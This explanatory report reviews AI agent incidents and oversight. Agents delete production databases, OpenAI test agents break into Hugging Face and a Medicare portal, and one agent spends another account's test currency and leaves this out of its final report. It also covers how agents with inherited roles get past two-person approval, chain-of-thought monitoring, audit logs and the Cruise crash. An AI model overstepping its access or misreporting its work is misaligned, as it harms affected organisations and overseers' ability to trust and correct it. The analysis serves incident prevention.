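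Terraform can't reach these copies, but they are still in the same AWS account, so an agent with full access to that account could delete them. It is safer to keep the backups in a second account and let the live system add new ones but not alter or delete old ones. Then the live system's credentials can't be used to destroy old backups, even if they are stolen or misused.

How much a company loses depends on how old its last usable backup is when the database is deleted, and how long the service then stays down. The restored database is missing everything entered after that backup, and customers cannot enter anything new until the service works again.

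In an invented example, a car rental website takes 30 bookings an hour, day and night:

- **Friday, 3:40 pm:** an agent deletes the database.
- **3:50 pm:** staff notice.
- **4:00 pm:** they begin a restore, which takes two hours.
- **6:00 pm:** the website works again.

The website is down for 2 hours and 20 minutes and misses 70 bookings. The number of existing bookings it loses depends on the backup:

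| Last usable backup | Service returns | Existing bookings missing | New bookings not taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days earlier | Friday, 6 pm | 64,800 | 70 |
| 2 am that day | Friday, 6 pm | 410 | 70 |
| 3 pm that day | Friday, 6 pm | 20 | 70 |
| 3 pm that day, but the provider needs two more days to find it | Sunday, 6 pm | 20 | 1,510 |

More frequent backups reduce the losses in the third column, and faster recovery reduces those in the fourth. In the last row, the backup is nearly perfect, but the total loss of bookings is still larger than with the nightly backup. Losing an existing booking is worse than missing a new one, because the customer may arrive to find no car, while someone who cannot book on Friday may try again or go elsewhere.

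Some databases avoid most of the first loss by keeping a continuous history of changes. According to Replit's data recovery guide, users can restore a live database to any second within the past seven days by default. Restoring the invented website to one second before 3:40 pm would lose almost no data.

The method works less well for damage that goes unnoticed. If an agent has been overwriting phone numbers since Monday and someone finds out on Thursday, restoring Monday's data also removes three days of genuine bookings. Staff would have to save those bookings first and then add them again. If nobody finds out for eight days, the seven-day history no longer contains a clean copy, which is a good reason to also keep some older backups, even infrequent ones.

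### Who should have prevented the deletions?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying live systems, and he had paid for what he considered the best available model. He also cited a December 2025 incident in which an agent kept running commands against the user's instructions, after which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the tool's planning mode. He was harsher about Railway, because it carried out deletions immediately and issued broad tokens, which exposed all its customers.

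Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that critics accused PocketOS of giving the agent too much access, and that Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." This is only a partial defence, because the agent could read the file containing a working token and so had access whether or not anyone intended it. Crane's stronger argument is that he did not know what the token could do. Cooper described the agent to ABC News as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, but he also acknowledged that the old API command lacked the delay Railway used elsewhere.

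Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article. A model maker can train its models to be more careful, which would help every company that uses them. But Anthropic could not know that a domain token in one of PocketOS's files would give access to the live database.

This argument was harder to make about Replit, because the same company supplied the agent and ran the platform that connected it to the database. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The Stack, however, suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual instead of believing the agent about rollback. Grigorev blamed himself. He does not think Claude was at fault for running a command he had let through, and says his process should never have let the agent reach the live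 system.

Legal liability aside, Railway has the weakest excuse for not preventing the PocketOS loss. It had already built a 48-hour deletion delay for its website, and another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the API 11 days earlier. Railway extended the delay to the API within days of the PocketOS case becoming public, a change that protects even customers who have never thought about token permissions. But only PocketOS knew how much its customers depended on the data. A daily copy with a different provider would have limited the loss to a day's bookings, whatever Cursor, Anthropic or Railway did.

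## Amazon's Kiro outage and a lost television season: disputes over the cause

Jer Crane and Alexey Grigorev published detailed accounts of how agents deleted their databases, and nobody disputed that an agent had sent the command. In two other cases, an AWS outage in December 2025 and the loss of a season of Swedish television in October 2026, unnamed sources blamed an AI agent and the company blamed a person. Neither company has published the records that could show who was right.

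### Two accounts of the AWS outage

The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported on it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays their account, in which engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings in which the program ran. Rebuilding an environment can clear a persistent fault, but customers may lose the service until the new environment works.

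Amazon responded with a public correction that blamed a misconfigured role. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a task.

| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Was Kiro involved? | Yes, and it caused the outage | Yes, but this was a "coincidence" |
| What did Kiro do? | It deleted and recreated an environment | The public correction does not mention a deletion |
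| What access did the engineer have? | Enough to act without a second person's approval | "Broader permissions than expected" |
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | It was "brief" |
| How serious was it? | "Small but entirely foreseeable" | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Was there a second incident? | Yes, at AWS | Yes, but not at AWS |

Both sides accept that Kiro was in use and that the engineer's access was too broad. Only the newspaper's sources say that Kiro chose the deletion. The outage lasted 13 hours, nearly as long as the AWS outage of October 2025, but customers who couldn't look up their spending could still run their websites.

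The second incident reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools. Amazon's correction called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but did not deny that an incident had occurred. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere within Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*).

*Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, describes both accounts of the December outage, but its automatic classification gives "AI" as the main cause. Anyone who counts incidents by that label will treat the dispute as settled.

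### How an agent can get past a two-person rule

A two-person rule requires one person to propose a change and another to approve it. According to the Financial Times, AWS would normally have required a second approval, but the engineers in both incidents did not need one. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions. The details of the December case are not public, but inherited permissions can defeat a two-person rule like this:

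1. An engineer takes on a role that can change the live system directly.
2. The engineer starts an agent, which inherits the role.
3. The agent sends a request to delete an environment.
4. The server checks whether the role permits deletion. It does, so the server deletes the environment.

This sequence involves no second person. Companies often enforce the two-person rule in the software engineers use to submit planned changes. A role with direct access bypasses that software, so an agent with such a role can avoid the check without deceiving anyone.

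AWS told CRN that Kiro by default requests authorization before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). But the person who started the agent also answers these requests, so only one person has to approve an action. The default setting also doesn't establish what happened in December. Kiro may have requested authorization and the engineer agreed, or someone may have turned the requests off.

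Giving the agent its own account makes its requests identifiable, but it can also create a loophole in two-person approval. If the agent proposes a change and the engineer who started it approves, the software counts two accounts although only one person was involved. The rule therefore has to require approval from someone other than the person who started the agent, and the agent must not be able to approve anything.

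After the outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live system. The phrase does not specify what the reviewer approves. A colleague who has to approve the deletion itself can refuse it, but if they only approve an hour of access, an agent can still delete the environment during that hour.

Reviewing every command, instead of only the irreversible ones, would bring back the inattention Anthropic measured among its testers. Amazon's top security engineer has made a similar argument about human approval, according to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026).

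### Amazon's rules for AI-assisted changes

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises what the Financial Times and CNBC found in internal documents. A briefing for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern dating from the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

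Accounts differ on what this friction involved. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that there were new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

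NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical retail systems, with two reviews for each change. If that rule applies to all changes, whether written by people or AI, Amazon could introduce it and still truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. The reported senior sign-off would still conflict with that denial. Amazon has confirmed only the peer review at AWS and an update to its internal guidance after the retail incidents, and the rest comes from leaked documents.

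Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon was also pressing its staff to use these tools, with managers setting a goal of 80% weekly use and tracking adoption closely. Clubic's *Problème IA ou humain ?* suggests that this pressure may explain why engineers ran Kiro on live systems with broad permissions. That is plausible, but no public evidence connects the target to the December outage.

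In October 2026, Terkowitz published an internal memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026). The memo calls measures such as AI adoption "deeply flawed" and warns against using them as targets. It also urges engineers who do not yet use AI in their daily work to start as soon as possible.

### The lost season of *The Challenge*

The production company Mastiff makes the reality contest *The Challenge Sverige* for the Swedish broadcaster TV4. The second season was due to start on 22 November 2026. About five weeks earlier, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that Mastiff had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent had erased the fully edited season. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, the claim came from unnamed sources, who also said several hundred days of work were lost.

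TV4 confirmed the loss and postponed the season to 2027, but its explanation changed over the day. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* gives the order:

1. TV4 said it knew nothing about the AI claim. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.
2. Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, denied that an "independently acting AI agent" was involved and said the main problem was a failed backup.
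3. At about 3 pm, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

TV4's own news desk had at first repeated the AI claim, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

Lindqvist's wording did not rule out an agent that a person had started and instructed, but *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 later found human error with no AI involved. This is the only account based on a stated investigation. However, TV4 has kept the details private, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes, and Lindqvist had ruled out an independent agent before it was clear what had happened. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Aftonbladet's sources had seen a log or were repeating what a colleague told them.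 On this evidence, the case is not a confirmed agent failure.

The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again. A working backup would probably have saved the November premiere no matter who deleted the files, and Mastiff can repair its backups without settling the dispute. But it needs to know the cause to prevent another deletion. If an agent erased the season, Mastiff should restrict what agents can delete, but that restriction would not help if an editor picked the wrong folder.

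### What an audit log for agents should contain

Six records would settle most of both disputes:

| Record | Question about AWS | Question about Mastiff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Did Kiro or the engineer send the deletion? | Was any agent connected to the server? |
| Instructions | Did the engineer ask for a deletion or only a repair? | If there was an agent, what was its task? |
| Each tool call, with its time | What did Kiro delete, and in what order? | Which command removed the season? |
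| Credential used | Which role applied, and what did it permit that day? | Whose login could delete the files? |
| Approver | Did anyone agree, and what did the request tell them? | Did anyone confirm the deletion? |
| System's response | When did the deletion take effect? | Did the server report an error? |

An invented entry for an outage like the one at AWS might look like this:

- **Agent:** repair agent 7, started by engineer Berg
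- **Instruction:** "Fix the failing cost report"
- **Tool call, 14:02:11:** delete the live reporting environment
- **Credential:** Berg's administrator role, which permits deletion
- **Approver:** none required
- **Response:** environment deleted

With this entry, the Financial Times's sources and Amazon would both be largely right, because the agent chose to delete the environment when the engineer had asked only for a repair, and the role was too broad. If the instruction had been "delete and recreate the live reporting environment", the decision to delete it would have been Berg's.

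A company usually has to assemble such an entry from the agent's software, which holds the instruction and the tool calls, and the server, which holds the credential and the response. If the agent uses Berg's role, the server's log may show only Berg. One remedy is to attach a session number to every request the agent sends, so an investigator can match the two logs.

The log must also survive the incident. If Mastiff had kept its only log on the production server, whoever or whatever deleted the season might have deleted the log too. A copy of the log, like a backup, should be on a separate system where the agent's credential can't alter it.

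It is harder to prove that no agent was involved, because an agent using an editor's login might not appear in the log as an agent. To support TV4's account, Mastiff would need a record of the deletion under a particular person's login and good evidence that no agent was using that login at the time.

Huo and colleagues recommend the full trajectory as evidence, but reading it from the beginning is laborious. For a deletion, an investigator can instead start from the server's record of the request and work backwards to the error message or instruction that preceded it. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the command doesn't prove what produced the command, but it is better evidence than a "confession" written afterwards, because the outcome could not have influenced it.

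In one of Amazon's retail incidents, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool changed nothing itself, so a log of its actions on the retail systems would be empty. Companies that let staff act on an agent's advice also need to keep its answers and the documents it used.

Good records don't settle a public dispute if only the company can read them. The Financial Times reported that AWS had written an internal review of the December outage, so Amazon probably knows what Kiro did. It could publish the engineer's instruction and the agent's command without exposing any customer's data.

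### Could any tool have caused the same outage?

Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". In one sense this is almost certainly true, because if the role permitted the deletion, an engineer who typed the same command would have caused the same outage. AWS's 2017 storage failure began with a mistyped command and did not involve AI.

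Kiro's involvement was not necessarily a coincidence, because a role that is too broad and the agent using it can both contribute to a deletion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers carry out 1,000 repairs using such a role and delete a live environment once, while agents carry out 1,000 similar repairs with the same role and delete one five times. Correcting the role would prevent all six deletions, and having engineers do the agents' repairs would prevent about four.

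Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This is weak reassurance because such errors are rare. At the invented rates, Amazon would need to compare roughly 3,000 repairs made with AI tools to 3,000 made without them to have a good chance of detecting even a fivefold difference. The repairs would also have to be equally difficult, since engineers might give agents only the easy ones.

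The words "any developer tool" also cover very different tools. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone has written that step into it, whereas an agent can delete one when asked for a repair, as can an engineer. Clubic argues that a human developer would have had to justify the choice to a colleague, but that does not hold if the engineer needed nobody's approval either.

The Decoder thinks Amazon's explanation is hard to reconcile with its adding safeguards only after the outage. But a safeguard such as peer review is a sensible response to excessive access, whether an engineer or an AI tool used it. The term "user error" is the weaker part of Amazon's explanation. If the permissions were broader than expected, the engineer may not have known about them, and Amazon has not said who set up the role. In March, Amazon gave a more useful account of one of its retail incidents,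 admitting that its own systems had let an engineering team's mistake do more damage than it should have.

Another company can adopt Amazon's remedy without accepting its account of the cause, because a role with narrower permissions limits agents, scripts and engineers. The dispute matters when the company decides whether agents should have the same role as the engineers who start them. Until it has figures on how often agents and engineers make such mistakes, it can give agents a role that cannot delete live environments and have engineers make the few deletions that a repair requires.

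## OpenAI, 2026: agent actions found days or months later

Amazon and Mastiff kept their records private, but OpenAI has published enough about some incidents with its own agents to show how long it took to find out about them. In three cases from June and July 2026, it took between nine days and three months.

All three incidents happened during OpenAI's internal training or testing. Agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent researching medical spending obtained non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. An agent updating a cryptocurrency trading app spent test currency, which has no monetary value, from an account it had no permission to use.

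The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, Digital Trends, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Test cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 11–13 July | 19 June (18 June in the US) | 26 June |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
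| From which records | Hugging Face's attack logs, then an OpenAI security alert | Stored records of past agent runs | Stored records of older models' activity |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August | 25 September |
| OpenAI's time to detect | 9 days | Up to 54 days | 91 days |
| Whom OpenAI told | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | The agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | The public, in a later incident report |

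OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If Hugging Face had not noticed its attacker, the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden much longer.

### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The Record reports that Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 logged events to work from, and Scientific American reports that the company's own AI helped detect and investigate the breach. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

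OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, where agents were still active. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and it found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies compared records and connected the two cases within a day. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

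The nine days run from the start of the attack, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

- **Late May:** an internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet when it should not.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** after an outage, another alert leads responders to evidence that someone has taken over an internal service. OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it.
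- **7 July:** the cybersecurity tests resume.
- **11 July:** the attack on Hugging Face begins.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. The responders on 27 June had already linked the alert to that message board. OpenAI had therefore detected the problem, but the information did not reach someone who would act on it. OpenAI had two weeks to act between the June alert and the attack, compared with the 45 minutes Knight's staff had.

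The account of these missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes every warning before the attack and the alert after it.

### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, after searching records of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 am on 10 September, Australian time. That was 83 days after the breach. (Counting from the US date of 18 June gives 84.)

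The email went to an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found it the next afternoon in a daily check of the inbox, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about this on 19 September.

| Stage | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI documented it | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
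| From the email until agency staff saw it | 1.5 days |
| From then until the portal was offline | 4 days |

About 94% of the delay came before the email arrived, although Services Australia could have read it sooner. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Still, for at least 29 days OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government website that the agency did not know about, and anyone else who found it could also have used it.

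### Live monitoring and later review

In *live monitoring*, software checks an agent's actions while it runs, and alerts a person or stops the agent if something looks wrong. In *later review*, people or software search stored records after the run ends. Live monitoring can shorten the time to detect and the time to stop. Later review can only find actions that have already taken effect, but it lets the company warn those affected and repair what it can.

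OpenAI already had live monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a task. The monitors covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most internal coding, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

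That claim is plausible but hard to judge from outside the company. OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and finding a known attack in old records is easier than recognising a new one. The alert would also have needed a different response from the one given on 27 June.

Once investigators know what one incident looked like, they can search months of records for similar ones, including behaviour that no monitor was set up to detect at the time. This works only if the company still has the records. A company that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days could not have found the Medicare breach 54 days later, or the spent test currency after 91 days.

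### When the final report leaves out a step

The agent in the cryptocurrency case reported that it had finished its task but, according to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, did not mention in its final report that it had spent another account's balance. It did mention this in its recorded chain of thought, where it questioned whether using the money was ethical, then concluded that it was fine because the account was publicly accessible and the currency was worthless.

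A person who reads only the final report of such a task sees a success, and checking the result doesn't reveal the mistake because the result is real. For example, an office agent might book a delivery but charge it to the wrong department. It reports, "Delivery booked for Tuesday," and the van arrives on Tuesday. Nobody learns of the mistake until the department it charged checks its accounts at the end of the month.

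The omission need not be deliberate. A summary of several hundred steps has to leave most of them out, and the agent chooses which ones. Even if a deployer asks for fuller reports, the agent still writes them, so it is safer to have the payment system list every account the agent charged and for the deployer to compare that list with what the task required.

### How much can a review team read?

Reading the full records avoids this problem but takes time. A hypothetical company has ten reviewers who each read for six hours a day. Each needs 15 minutes to read the record of one hour of an agent's work, so together they can cover 240 hours of work a day, which is enough for 30 agents working eight hours each.

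| Agents | Hours of activity a day | Share the team can read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 240 | 100% |
| 100 | 800 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 3% |

With 1,000 agents, the company would need more than 330 reviewers to read everything. If the ten reviewers read a random 3% of the activity, they have a 78% chance of catching an error that occurs in 50 different hours, but only a 3% chance of catching one that occurs once, like the PocketOS deletion.

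Monitoring software can narrow the search. If it flags 2% of the activity, the team has 160 hours of records to check, which takes 40 of its 60 reading hours. The team should spend the other 20 on a random sample of the unflagged activity to find out what the software misses.

An incident can also be spread across many agents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that 700 agents carried out 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). That averages about 25 actions per agent, so someone reading one agent's record would have seen very little of the attack.

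OpenAI's review covers far more data than people could read. A person who spent one minute on each of a billion runs would need about 1,900 years. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI uses AI models to search roughly 50 petabytes of data on around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few other companies could pay for such a search, so they have more reason to limit what their agents can do from the start.

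### What OpenAI changed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

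Under the new rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the 27 June test continue, provided OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The test actually continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule's two half-hour periods still leave time for damage. At the average pace alleged in the lawsuit, the agents would have carried out about 290 actions in an hour, though that is less than 2% of the total. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company, and to end them automatically if the people it alerts do not respond.

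In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run of this kind. If METR can publish unfavourable findings, this should give outsiders a better view than they got from the seven days METR and Redwood examined in July.

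### The delay in telling those affected

OpenAI apologised to Australians on 29 September, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported, and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. He said it had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

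Hugging Face had shown in July that a company can publish what it knows and correct it later. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face announced the attack while still assessing the effects on customers, added a detailed timeline on 27 July, and afterwards corrected the duration and some of the attribution. The first notice, though incomplete, helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' work four days after it appeared. There is a case for waiting, because an early warning may be wrong and false alarms make people less attentive, but Services Australia could have checked its logs and closed the portal in August if OpenAI had told it only the name of the website and the date.

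OpenAI had also not disclosed an earlier episode. On 4 September, outside researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki, which they reconstructed from the wiki's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged the non-disclosure and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers think OpenAI's staff probably knew in June, because the posts stopped soon after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to the company. OpenAI could check this inference against its own logs.

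*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says the first reports under the new rules came on 16 September and covered six incidents. An Australian official's email, quoting press coverage, gives the deadlines as six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have been 28 August, 13 days before Services Australia got its email. However, these deadlines are for public reports, and OpenAI decides when an incident is ready. Kwon's separate promise to notify affected organisations immediately matters more to those organisations. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

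### How far do these tests resemble ordinary company use?

The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test that its customers' agents normally have. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution, and the agents kept working on them with very large amounts of computing. In OpenAI's own measurements on this one test, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold.

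The other two cases are closer to office work, although the agents also lacked some of the usual safeguards. Many companies might ask an agent to research health spending or update an app. Their agents often have valid credentials for customer records and payments, so they can cause harm without breaking into anything, as happened at PocketOS.

Laboratory results can also mislead in either direction. In December, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reported on an OpenAI article warning that a model can pass fixed safety tests but behave differently in real use, partly because capable models may recognise a test. In one study, models that reasoned more about how they were being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A company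 that buys an agent can do this on a smaller scale by first running the agent on copies of the company's systems, with the permissions it will have later, and reading every record while there are few enough to read.

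## Cruise and Waymo: a car that moved wrongly and cars that waited

Some mistakes in OpenAI's systems stayed hidden for months, but a driverless taxi can injure someone within seconds. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. During a power cut in the same city on 20 December 2025, some taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, stood at unlit traffic lights and held up other vehicles while they waited for remote staff to confirm that they could go.

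The Cruise collision is unusually well documented. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated its aftermath for Cruise and GM, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, after removing some technical passages from the Exponent report.

### How the Cruise car came to drag a pedestrian

The pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

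| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at about 19 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | It registers a fault in its wheel speeds and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

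Analyses differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Its software had tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car had several ways to avoid the impact. Exponent concludes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

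Exponent's own figures seem to favour the first view. It calculates that the car would have avoided contact if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand. A car programmed to brake as soon as the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to spare. A human driver probably could not have braked in time, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and then more than a second to brake. Exponent's reasons may be in the passages Cruise removed.

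The car dragged the pedestrian because its software mistook a frontal collision for a side collision. The software inferred the point of impact from her last recorded position. She was lying almost out of view of the car's lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light), which picked up only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car rather than in front of it. It was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision, which it ranked as less severe.

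The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the first error.

### Why a safety manoeuvre was the wrong action

Pulling over after a collision is normally safer, because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Driverless cars do this to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, a low-risk state they fall back to when a problem occurs. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) traces the dragging to this safety function, which went wrong because the car had not detected the person underneath.

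To choose correctly between pulling over and staying put, the software needed accurate information about where the impact had occurred, whether anyone was under the car and which lane the car was in, but it had all three wrong. Staying put would have required it only to detect that a collision had occurred, which it did.

The dragging ended when the software detected that the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others and treated the mismatch as a fault that required an immediate stop. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block.

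Nobody could have intervened, because the car stood still for less than a tenth of a second before it set off again. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona gave it no input until after the final stop. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before moving again, including to pull over.

It would probably have worked here, since a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. But the remote staff would have had to notice them, and accounts of what they saw that evening conflict. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* says the staff seemed to know of the dragging almost immediately, but according to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, they had classed the accident as a minor collision. Exponent could time the car's movements to a hundredth of a second from the available data, but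 Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what the staff saw.

No one could undo the movement either, because reversing the car could have injured the woman again. Emergency crews told the remote staff several times to keep the car still, and firefighters used heavy rescue tools to lift it off her. She survived with severe injuries.

### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

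Word of the dragging spread slowly inside Cruise:

- **Evening of 2 October:** a contractor at the scene photographs a trail of blood leading to the car.
- **2:14 am:** the car's full 45-second video is ready to view, but the system sends no notification until the rest of the car's data has uploaded.
- **3:45 am:** a director works out from data at the remote centre that the car probably moved with the pedestrian underneath, and posts this in a chat channel with 77 colleagues.
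- **6:00 am:** more than 100 staff join a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging.
- **6:28 am:** staff receive a link to the full video.

Senior leaders knew about the dragging by the time Cruise briefed officials later that morning, but they were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed their car and did not mention the Nissan. Well into the afternoon, Cruise was telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". It planned to show officials the video and answer their questions, but not to describe the dragging unless someone asked.

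Three regulators mattered most. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety across the US, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued Cruise's driverless permits, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services.

| Recipient | What Cruise provided | Did Cruise describe the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, morning of 3 October | A video call on which the footage kept failing; the full video by file that afternoon | No |
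| DMV, 3 October | A video; the two sides disagree about how much of it played | No |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments, 3 October | The full video, several times, without faults | Only when officials asked |
| NHTSA, reports of 3 and 10 October | A written account of the collision | No |
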